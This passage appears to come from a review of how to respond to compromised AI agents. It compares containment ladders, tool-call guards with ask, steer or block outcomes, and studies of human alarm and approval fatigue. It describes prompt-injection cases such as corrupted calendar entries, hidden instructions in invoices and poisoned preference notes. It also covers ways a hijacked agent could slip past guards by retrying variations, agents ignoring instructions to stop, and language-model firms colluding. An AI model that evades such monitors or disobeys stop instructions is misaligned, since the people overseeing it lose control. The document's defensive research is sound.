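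Further tests used language models to prepare meeting rooms in a physical smart home. Each model that read a corrupted calendar entry accepted it. Without containment, the agents then sent wrong lamp commands and announcements, but under either quarantine or the selective mode they sent none after the alert. When the fault began with the main planning agent, quarantine left all six of the user's questions unanswered, while the selective mode let the assistant answer five correctly.

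The selective mode protects only what its owner has chosen to protect. In another test, an assistant read a corrupted device schedule before the alert. The selective mode blocked the assistant's lamp commands but let it give about 33 answers based on the bad schedule, because Zhan and colleagues had left answers unprotected. That may be acceptable for questions about lamps, but if the invoice agent told a clerk the wrong account number, the clerk might pay that account by hand.

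These results support selective responses more than graded verdicts. The alert was the same in each comparison, and Airlock's advantage came from choosing which agents and actions to stop, not from responding more mildly to a less serious grade. The alerts were also always correct, so the tests don't show what happens after a false alarm. Withdrawn permissions could then be a serious nuisance, because Airlock never restores them automatically.

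Airlock gives an incident a separate status, "indeterminate", when it doesn't yet have enough evidence to confirm containment, and keeps its existing holds in place. This avoids releasing an agent by mistake but can't stop an agent that Airlock hasn't yet connected to the fault. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, evidence arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Airlock never falsely reported containment, but only 1 of 22 runs was clean after the alert.

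### Getting permissions back

A graded scheme also needs a way to restore autonomy. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes an "autonomy governor" that takes autonomy away quickly and returns it slowly. The levels for an agent's actions range from acting alone, through drafting an action for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. A failed check immediately raises the requirement by one level for that kind of action only, so a failure on payments would leave the invoice agent free to read documents.

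The requirement falls by one level only after the agent's pass rate has stayed above an upper threshold for a set number of checking cycles. It stays the same while the pass rate is between this threshold and a lower one, which avoids constant switching. If the signed record of past checks is broken, the governor treats every check in it as a failure, so an attacker can't regain autonomy by damaging the record.

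The longer recovery takes, the more time sound agents spend under raised requirements. The draft describes one version that requires consecutive passes to drop a level. If a sound agent fails 1 check in 100 by chance, it will face a raised requirement at least 18% of the time when it needs 20 passes in a row, and at least 63% of the time when it needs 100. Zagarella therefore recommends matching the recovery period to the consequences of the action.

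The draft is inconsistent about when the requirement rises. In one passage, a single failure always raises it, while in another it rises only if the pass rate falls below the lower threshold. If that threshold is 80% and the agent has failed 1 of its last 20 checks, the first rule raises the requirement and the second does not. The draft also reports no experiment measuring how often a hijacked agent passes its checks under supervision and misbehaves afterwards.

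*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested escalating penalties that could be eased, although their purpose was to discourage bad behaviour. Pairs of language models ran competing firms and chose how much of two products to make. Without penalties, they often divided the market between them. A rule-based detector looked for this pattern, and a separate program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions from the market. Warnings and suspensions expired, and firms could reduce their fines by competing normally again.

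Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs with no rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt, and 5.6% with the ladder. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. A graded response can therefore change what agents do. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test immediate suspension, so the experiment can't show whether starting with milder steps was better. It also doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the fines.

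Their agents pursued profit and could anticipate the penalties, but a person who hijacks the invoice agent loses nothing when the company fines it. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, sanctions can deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention, but they work on an agent without memory only by limiting what it can do. The protocol also limits how long a broken agent can stay in quarantine. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves to the ordinary sanctions, which end in a ban.

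### Who carries out the response

All these ladders assume that the response takes effect. In AEGIS and Airlock, software outside the agent enforces it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) instead builds incident response into the agent's own loop, detecting a problem and guiding the agent to contain it with the agent's tools. Its reported success rates are above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and creating rules against similar ones. This could work well for honest mistakes, but it seems a poor way to contain a hijacked agent, since the attacker may control the component that must carry out the repair.

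Even a sound agent may not follow an instruction to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports tests in which a server's banner told agents to stay out or slow down. The agents distinguished between the two instructions, but GPT-4o obeyed the instruction to stay out in only 15 of 20 trials, while the smaller GPT-4o mini always obeyed it. An agent also has no built-in sense of how quickly it is making requests, so a company that relies on throttling should limit the requests itself.

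Using another AI to choose the response introduces a different kind of error. *OpenSec* (2026) describes tests of four language models as security responders, each on 40 simulated incidents. When the models acted, they identified the real threat but also took wrong containment actions, a problem that better detection wouldn't fix. A fixed ladder at least limits the responder's choices, provided its designers matched the actions to the grades sensibly.

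### The ladders compared

The table leaves out AIR and the server instructions, which don't assign a fixed set of actions to grades.

| System | Grades | Actions, mildest first | Reversible? | Route back to normal | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, by Li and colleagues | Compliant and four levels of violation | Throttle, remove file access, suspend, terminate and revoke credentials | All but the last | None described | Random challenges discourage late reports, but there is no separate verdict |
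| MI9, by Wang and colleagues | Violation score, weighted by the agent's tier | Monitor, block new plans, restrict tools, isolate; terminate if these fail | All but termination | Human review for some levels | Assumes a minimum of evidence and processes late events as they arrive |
| Autonomy governor, by Zagarella | Pass or fail, combined into a pass rate | Act alone, ask for confirmation, wait for authorisation | Yes, one level at a time | A sustained high pass rate | A broken record counts as failure |
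| Airlock, by Zhan and colleagues | Alert or no alert, plus how far the fault has spread | Hold tasks or outputs, withdraw permissions or credentials | Temporary holds only | The selective mode releases holds it no longer needs; permissions stay withdrawn | "Indeterminate", with holds kept |
| Market ladder, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Signs of collusion and the firm's current status | Warn, fine, suspend | Warnings and suspensions expire | Time, or a return to normal competition | Does not arise, because all market data are public |

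The last two columns show why a company couldn't adopt most of these ladders unchanged. If AEGIS throttled the invoice agent at ten in the morning, someone would have to decide when to restore its speed before the noon payments. AEGIS also has no verdict for an agent whose evidence stops arriving.

### Testing a ladder against termination

Prototypes can show that a mechanism works and how quickly. For example, AEGIS can detect a breach within its reporting interval, and Airlock can hold an action before it reaches a lamp. But prototypes can't show how often real agents are compromised, and a test that leaves out false alarms can make the wrong response look best.

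With the costs in the first table, termination is the best response if every alarm in a test is real, but restriction is better if only 9% are. The tests of AEGIS contained attacks and harmless jobs but no false alarms, so neither response was ever applied to a sound agent. Airlock's comparisons used only real faults, but they did count the healthy work that each response destroyed.

Li and colleagues could run a more useful comparison with their existing simulation, which replays fixed attacks and harmless workflows. They could tighten some profiles until harmless jobs raised false alarms, then replay everything twice, once with the four-step ladder and once with immediate termination. For each run, they would measure how much data leaked and how much work somebody had to repeat. Because they would know which jobs contained attacks, they could recalculate the totals for different proportions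 of real alarms and find the proportion at which the ladder stopped being worthwhile.

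## Experiments with three or more outcomes for each agent action

The ladders in the prototypes act on a whole agent. A check can also act on a single step, by examining each tool call the agent proposes before the call runs. Such a check is usually called a guardrail, or guard, and many guards are language models. If the invoice agent proposes a payment to an unfamiliar account, a guard can hold that payment while the agent keeps reading invoices.

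A binary guard either lets the call run or stops it. Researchers have tried two intermediate outcomes, in which the guard either asks a person to approve the call or returns it to the agent with feedback so that the agent can propose something else. Asking for approval takes up a person's time and relies on that person's judgment. Feedback doesn't require a person's time, but the agent receiving it may be hijacked.

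### Asking the user

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They argue that a single "unsafe" label combines two kinds of action. The guard should refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants. It should ask when an action would be fine if the user intended it, but the request leaves the purpose or the target unclear.

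The researchers collected examples by running agents on nine real office programs, including a password store, a ticketing system and electronic health records, all filled with invented data. They added tasks from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. This produced 9,203 labelled steps, of which they kept 1,436 for testing.

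In the next table, a needless question is one the guard asked about an action it should have run without asking. A missed question is one the guard should have asked before running an action.

| Guard | Overall accuracy | Unacceptable actions refused | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| The same small model before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
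| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

A small model can therefore learn the boundaries the researchers set. Most of the 18 untrained models tended to make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked few needless questions mainly because it asked few questions at all.

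These scores don't show that three outcomes are better than two, because asking is scored as the only right answer for some actions. In the test set, the right answer was to execute 38.2% of the actions, ask about 34.0% and refuse 27.7%, so a guard that could only execute or refuse would score at most 65.9%.

Asking users about actions in the middle group helps when their answers vary and are usually right. If users would approve every such action, asking only causes delay, and if they would reject every one, the guard could refuse without asking. The tests compared the guard's choices with labels and didn't include users' answers, so they don't show whether asking helps. Chen and colleagues also compared their guard's speed with that of a binary guard, Llama Guard 3. Their guard took 1.57 seconds per step and Llama Guard 3 took 0.15, while the agent itself took 3.75.

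The test set also contains far more doubtful actions than ordinary office work would. Suppose, out of 1,000 actions, the guard should allow 950, ask about 45 and refuse 5. At the error rates in the table, it would ask roughly 48 needless questions and at most 43 useful ones. People who see many needless questions may stop reading the guard's questions.

An owner can change how often the guard asks by adjusting a threshold, without retraining it. The guard gives each outcome a probability and refuses the action if refusal is the most probable. Otherwise, it excludes refusal and calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to "execute". If that share reaches the threshold, the action runs, and if not, the guard asks. The threshold that minimised the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for the password store, 0.50 for a database program and 0.38 for the ticketing system. Adjusting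 the threshold is a practical way to apply the earlier point that the same doubt calls for more caution when the stakes are higher.

The rule is flawed, though, because it can allow an action when the guard rates refusal almost as likely to be right. Suppose the guard gives a payment a 45% probability of "execute", 44% of "refuse" and 11% of "ask". The rule ignores "refuse" because it isn't the most probable outcome. "Execute" then has 45 of the remaining 56 points, or 80%, which passes even the password store's threshold, so the payment runs. Such cases may be rare, but a rule based on expected losses would have counted the 44%.

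The guard also takes as input a short note about the user's preferences. One user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another might have approved a routine task in advance. Where adding a note changed the right answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. With the invoice agent, a user could use such a note to approve the monthly stationery bill. Attackers would have reason to target the note, because anyone who can edit it can approve payments. Chen and colleagues therefore included poisoned notes that told the agent to cross a firm boundary, and they defined refusal so that no preference could override it.

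On an email program it had not been trained on, the guard was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its lead had been 18 points on the programs used in training, so familiarity probably explains part of that lead. The rate of needless questions rose from 5.1% to 16.5%, and a company that installed the guard on its own software should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

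### When several checks disagree

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four outcomes: allow, reflection, confirmation and block. Reflection gives the agent feedback without blocking the action, and confirmation pauses the action until the user approves it. If a company runs several guards on the same action and they disagree, the strictest outcome applies.

Each check gives only a yes or no, with a reason, and the owner's policy then assigns an outcome to each kind of violation. The response is therefore graded even though the verdicts are binary, and the four outcomes reflect what the owner decided in advance about each kind of violation, not how certain a check is.

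The strictest-outcome rule prevents users from overriding firm failures. If one check blocks a payment and another only asks for confirmation, the payment stays blocked. The rule is also predictable and doesn't need another model to weigh the checks.

However, each extra check adds false alarms, as it does under the worst-part rule for attestation results. MAS-Guard reduces them by running only the checks relevant to each event.

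The rule also ignores agreement between checks, so three independent calls for reflection still produce only a reflection. To use this agreement as evidence, a policy would have to count the warnings as well as rank them.

Reflection is a poor choice for irreversible actions. It doesn't block the action, so the agent may get the advice after a payment has gone through, for example. An owner should use it for mistakes that the agent can still correct, such as a badly worded search.

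Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks. The attacks included hidden instructions, leaks of private data and compromised agents within a team. The table shows the overall share of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% |
| FIDES, which isolates untrusted data | 8.2% |
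| ToolSafe, which checks tool calls | 10.6% |
| LlamaFirewall, a set of several checks | 22.1% |

MAS-Guard also had the lowest overall rate with the two other agents, at 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 8.8% for Grok-4.3. All three agents performed within the statistical margin of their unguarded results on harmless tasks when using MAS-Guard. GPT-5.6-Terra did not stay within that margin with FIDES or ToolSafe.

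More than half of the fall from 27.1% to 4.8% comes from one benchmark, OverThink, in which the attacker tries to make the agent spend computing power on needless reasoning. OverThink supplies about a third of the attacks, and their success rate fell from 34.5% to zero. For a payment agent, the more important reduction is on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to get a malicious tool to run and their success rate fell from 44.6% to 13.2%.

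Kachuee and colleagues then turned off groups of checks to see which mattered. The checks inside each agent alone brought the overall rate down to 7.8%, and checks on the meaning of messages between agents lowered it to 5.1%. The researchers didn't replace the four outcomes with two, so the tests don't show whether reflection or confirmation did anything a plain block would not have.

### A soft limit that rises

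RATION, the system that adds up risk across a task, blocks outright any action that breaks a limit drawn from the user's request. Before the task starts, a language model turns the request into limits such as a named recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. An ordinary program then enforces them. The limits are set before the agent reads anything from outside, so hidden instructions in an invoice can't loosen them.

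The softer limits cover what the user didn't specify, such as how many changes a similar task normally needs. These limits rise by 50% after each request to reconsider, reaching about 7.6 times their original value after five requests.

Suppose the limit is 10 calls that change data. If the agent persists, RATION interrupts it at the 11th call, then at the 16th, 23rd, 34th, 51st and 76th. This is more a schedule of reminders than a limit, because an agent that insists can always continue. The reminders also get further apart as the agent makes more of these calls.

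The first warning means only that the agent has done more than in 95% of past harmless runs. By the fifth, it has passed five times that level, which few honest tasks would reach. The chance of an attack is presumably much higher by then, but the agent is still only asked to reconsider. A better rule might keep the rising limit for the first two or three warnings and then require a person's approval. Du and colleagues mention asking the user, if one is present, as an option.

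Prompting a model to reconsider may still help, because it may then notice that it has followed a hidden instruction. The agent in the paper's example drops the attacker's task after one such prompt. But a soft limit on the number of calls offers little protection against an attack that needs only one, such as a payment to a fraudster, which takes no more calls than a payment to a supplier.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. They ran the hardest, DTap, which covers 14 fields of work, with GPT-5.4, and the other three with GPT-4.1. They chose models that could do the tasks but were vulnerable enough for the attacks to work sometimes. On the three benchmarks run with GPT-4.1, RATION let at most 1.4% of attacks succeed. The other defences differ from RATION in many ways besides their response.

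### Steering instead of blocking

A guard can also block a call and give the agent feedback, so that the original call never runs but the agent learns that it must try something else. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that can pass a call, block it or return a correction, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. If the agent reaches a fixed limit on retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the earlier feedback.

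The limit on retries matters because a hijacked agent gets feedback too. If a guard misses 10% of harmful calls and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries five variations has about a 41% chance of getting one through. Precise feedback raises that chance by showing the agent what to change. The tests in *StepGuard* (2026) prompt the agent to reflect on a blocked call but never show it the guard's reasoning, which limits what an attacker can learn but also makes the feedback less helpful to an honest agent.

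Extra attempts take time as well. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) presents a guard whose middle verdict is "update". Every check runs a second model, and every "update" also requires the agent to revise its plan. The paper leaves the balance between stopping attacks and finishing harmless tasks for further work.

Two sets of results suggest that steering can preserve useful work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) tracks which data each tool call depends on and checks the call against written rules. When a call breaks a rule, the agent gets feedback specific to the rule and the situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. Because the comparison is with an undefended agent, it doesn't separate the benefit of the feedback from that of the rules.

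The security company Check Point directly compared steering with blocking. According to the Finnish news site ETN, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. ETN gives no figures and doesn't say how often agents finished their tasks under blocking, so the size of steering's advantage over blocking is unknown. Check Point, which promotes steering, ran the tests in a research setting.

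Check Point advises stopping an agent at once if an outsider has taken it over, but steering one that is merely too determined to finish its task. This is sensible if the company can tell the two apart. But the invoice agent may make exactly the same call to open a forbidden folder whether it has been hijacked or is just overeager.

Steering can save only the work that blocking would have lost, which may not be much. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that control a body, such as a robot. The rule-based guard AgentSpec had a false-alarm rate of 3.4% on safe tasks, and the agent completed 63.8% of them, compared with 64.8% without a guard. Across the guards, completion generally fell as the false-alarm rate rose. A company whose binary guard rarely raises false alarms may therefore gain little from adding a middle outcome.

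### Why a suspicion score makes a poor firm rule

Some guards measure how much outside text influenced an action, because a hijacked agent usually acts on something it has read. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines such a score. A language model estimates how strongly the context supports the proposed action, then repeats the estimate once without the user's request and once without the outside text. If the outside text provides more of the support than the request does, the action looks more like an attack.

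The difficulty is that honest actions also depend on outside text. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may supply Alice's account number, or the agent may look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same payment either way.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases like this, changing only where the required information came from. When it came from a tool instead of the user, the score looked more like an attack in all 24 cases, with either Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B as the scorer. They also changed the action to one nobody had authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. This looked more suspicious overall, but on average it shifted the score less than the harmless change of source did.

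Therefore, no threshold could separate the harmless cases from the matched unauthorised actions. A threshold that flagged none of the harmless cases also missed most of the unauthorised actions. It might still raise false alarms in practice, because zero false alarms in only 24 independent cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

The score would be especially awkward for the invoice agent. The agent takes account numbers from invoices, so genuine payments would look suspicious every day. A firm failure should mean that the agent has broken a condition, but the score doesn't test whether anybody authorised the payment.

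It can still be useful as a warning. Suppose it flags 60% of unauthorised payments and 20% of authorised ones. A flag then triples the odds that a payment is unauthorised, so if 1 payment in 1,000 is unauthorised, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Under the thresholds calculated earlier, that justifies a restriction before the noon batch but not before a small payment. The company could hold the batch and compare each payee with its register of suppliers, which tests permission directly. A mismatch could count as a firm failure.

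Ahad and colleagues also tested two complete guards. One of them, AgentWatcher, applies written rules to the outside text that most influenced an action. It separated authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged both when the text conflicted with it. Turning AgentWatcher on reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 60% to 28%.

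AttriGuard first tests whether the agent would still make the same call if outside text had less control over it, then sends calls that fail to a stricter review. The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls that reached it than of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls skipped the review, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones, so AttriGuard blocked only 36.3% of unauthorised calls overall and 47.1% of authorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

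### A correct label and a safe result

A guard can label actions fairly well and still barely improve what the agent ends up doing. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured both the labeling and its effect on the agent's behavior. Its guards label each proposed computer action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. They block actions with either of the last two labels, and the agent gets feedback and can revise its proposal.

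The best guard was right on 79.9% of 324 actions labelled by people. The researchers then gave an agent 45 desktop tasks with innocent instructions. Each task could be done safely but also offered a tempting, harmful shortcut, such as overwriting a file that the user hadn't mentioned.

| Result | No guard | Best guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Completed unsafely | 17 tasks | 15 tasks |
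| Neither | None | 2 tasks |

The guard reduced unsafe completions by only two, and safe completions didn't rise. On balance, its feedback stopped two tasks rather than helping the agent finish them safely.

One reason is that the labelled actions were mostly easier to judge. Of the 128 unsafe actions, 107 came from a model that had invented a different task partway through the original one. The other 21 came from tasks like the 45, where the harmful action leads towards the right goal. Guards did much worse on actions from those tasks.

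If a guard catches 80% of unsafe actions, an agent that tries three independent unsafe routes has about a 49% chance of getting at least one past it. Some labelling mistakes are harmless, though. A guard that labels an unsafe action "unrelated" still blocks it, because both labels trigger the same response.

AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions no more often than authorised ones in the matched cases, but it did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents run 14 other tasks to the end. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the guard and 2.9% with it. A block doesn't end the task, so the agent may later do what the user wanted, or may never do it. In the version they tested, an intervention could also affect whether a later call got the ordinary security check. A company that allows retries should therefore confirm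 that every retry goes through the same checks as the first attempt.

Ahad and colleagues found that an agent can pass a benchmark's test of success without taking the action the user authorised. If the invoice agent paid the right total to the wrong supplier, for example, a test that checked only the total would count the payment as a success.

### What the comparisons changed

To find out whether a middle outcome helps, researchers would have to keep the guard, agent and tasks the same and change only the response. The table shows what differed in each comparison.

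| Study | Outcomes for an action | Compared with | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Execute, ask or refuse | 18 models with the same three choices | The model, and whether it had been trained for the task |
| Kachuee and colleagues | Allow, reflection, confirmation or block | No guard and eight other defences | The checks and policies as well as the outcomes |
| Du and colleagues | Allow, hold for reconsideration or block | 13 other defences | The rules as well as the outcomes |
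| Summers and colleagues | Allow, or block with feedback | No defence | Whether there was any protection |
| Check Point's tests, as reported by ETN | Allow, or steer to an alternative | Direct blocking and no protection | Apparently the response, but without published figures in the report |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Allow, or block with feedback | No guard | Whether there was any guard |

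*StepGuard* uses the same agent, tasks, tools and feedback for every guard, so it compares guards fairly but doesn't compare responses. Only Check Point's tests appear to compare responses, and they concern feedback after a dangerous action rather than a middle verdict for a doubtful one. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that guards can reduce successful attacks, and some evidence that models can learn to separate doubtful actions from unacceptable ones. They don't show how much harm or lost work this separation prevents.

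The two kinds of middle outcome also need different amounts of evidence. If the company adds feedback to an existing block, the blocked payment still doesn't run, and a limit on retries controls most of the new risk. If it replaces the block with a question or a rising soft limit, a harmful payment that the block would have stopped may go through, so the company first needs to know how often the clerk or the agent would make the right decision.

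## How people respond to graded and binary alarms

A person's response to a warning depends partly on how the warning is expressed and how often earlier ones were false. Psychologists have studied both effects in simulations of jobs such as running a chemical plant. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which shows the operator how likely a problem is instead of just sounding or staying silent. Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. The researchers concluded that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants, so the evidence is weak.

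### Two, three and four stages

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin later compared graded and binary alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. After each alert, they had about five seconds to repair the container or let it pass. They lost the same number of points for repairing a good container as for passing a faulty one.

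In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave each of 44 students one of three alarm systems. Each system raised 68 alerts for 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The all-clear counts as a stage, so a three-stage system has two kinds of alert.

| System | Alert | Times shown | How often it was right | Times answered, on average |
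|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four alarm stages and the most with two. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, since the number of faulty containers that got through did not differ significantly between the systems. If the same held for AI agents, grading would lead to fewer needless interruptions of uncompromised agents but would not catch more compromised ones.

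In *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015), 48 people made more correct decisions with four- or five-stage alarms than with three-stage alarms, but there was no significant difference between four and five stages.

Grading can also help people choose which alerts to check. In an earlier version of the plant experiment, some participants could inspect a container before deciding. Those with a binary alarm did so after 92% of alarms, while those with a three-stage system did so after 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms. The three-stage group completed more chemical orders, and both groups made similarly few wrong decisions. However, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no advantage for graded alarms when checking was more burdensome.

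### Answering in proportion to reliability

Participants with the binary alarm answered 38 of the 68 alarms, although they could not tell true ones from false ones. When ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one carry equal penalties, the best policy is to answer every alarm if more than half are true and none if fewer than half are. Many people instead answer alarms at roughly the rate at which past alarms were true, which is called probability matching.

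Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave five groups of students alarms that were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. By the second half of the experiment, the 10% group answered about 16% of alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. Individual responses varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

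Ignoring alarms that are usually false was sensible in that experiment, but it could be a serious mistake with the invoice agent. Under the first cost table, restricting an agent with a 9% chance of being compromised lowers the expected cost from 9.1 to 3.6, even though the warning is false ten times out of eleven. If a clerk restricted the agent after only 16% of such warnings, the average cost would be about 8.2, and the warning would lose most of its benefit. A clerk who understood the costs might do better than the students, but would have to keep responding after many false alarms.

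Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data. This held even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload changed how people responded.

### When a low grade means "ignore"

About six of the 34 weaker warnings in the four-stage system were for faulty containers, but participants responded to only one of the 34. They treated this grade almost like an all-clear. This was reasonable given equal penalties, but it is unclear whether the extra grade did anything that a stricter binary alarm could not.

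Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students. They added a binary alarm that sounded only when the four-stage system would have shown a stronger warning or an alarm. It was right 69% of the time and missed about a fifth of the faults. But fewer faults got through with it than with any other system, because participants answered its alarms consistently. Of the 14 people using the four-stage system, 10 ignored most of the weaker warnings, and half treated the stronger ones like alarms.

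The four-stage system gave its users all the information in the stricter binary alarm, so they could have matched that alarm's results by answering every stronger warning and ignoring every weaker one. Blackwell's theorem applies to people who make the best use of each grade, so it doesn't guarantee that a real clerk will benefit from extra grades. The stricter alarm may still not suit agents, since a company may be unable to accept missing a fifth of compromises.

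Graded labels can also make people perform worse when the automated check is good. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search images of baggage for weapons and other forbidden items. Software labelled each bag using either two labels, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, with "Warning" and "Possible safe" added. When the software was right 90% of the time, participants distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones better with the binary labels, and with the graded labels they did worse than the software alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of label. Each reliability group had only six people, so the harm at 90% needs confirmation in a larger study.

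### People who approve agents' actions

The recent studies of people supervising AI agents show how often people approve harmful actions and how much the information on the screen matters. They do not compare graded verdicts with binary ones, and that comparison seems to be untested for agents.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' actions. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

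Each of four groups used a different approval screen and made 240 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
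| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with more information approved fewer harmful requests but took longer. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, because the statistical range included the possibility of no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Volunteers who see a harmful request half the time may also be more alert than a clerk who sees one a year.

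Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

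The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than separate approvals did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. About 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead, 148 in all, and participants had approved 133 of them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts, but it does show that a middle option can postpone a decision without improving it.

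Outside the laboratory, people often stop reading approval prompts or turn them off, a problem known as approval fatigue. Of 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information about what would happen to their files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't prove that an action is safe, and a company shouldn't relax its checks because of one.

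The early interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe paying less attention to an agent but might not notice it at the time. A better display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### From containers to agents

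The plant experiments' finding that frequent false alarms make people less responsive probably carries over to agents. Their estimates of how much grading helps are harder to apply, because almost a third of the containers were faulty. Compromised agents should be far rarer, so even a good check will produce mostly false warnings. The students also practised on 100 containers and learned how reliable each alert was, but a clerk may never find out whether most warnings about the invoice agent were correct.

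Speed is another difference. A student had about five seconds while the container waited, but an agent that keeps working could send many payments in the 33 seconds that reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took with the consequence screen. A warning can't protect the money unless software holds the payment while the clerk decides.

When there are many agents, it is impractical for people to review each alarm. The once-a-second check in the earlier example would produce about 8,600 false alarms a day across 1,000 agents. At 33 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 80 hours, or a full working day for ten people. Adding grades would not reduce that work unless software handled most of the warnings.

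Attackers also create a problem that the containers did not, because someone who can trigger harmless warnings could do so for a week, until the clerk started ignoring them, and then send the fraudulent payment.

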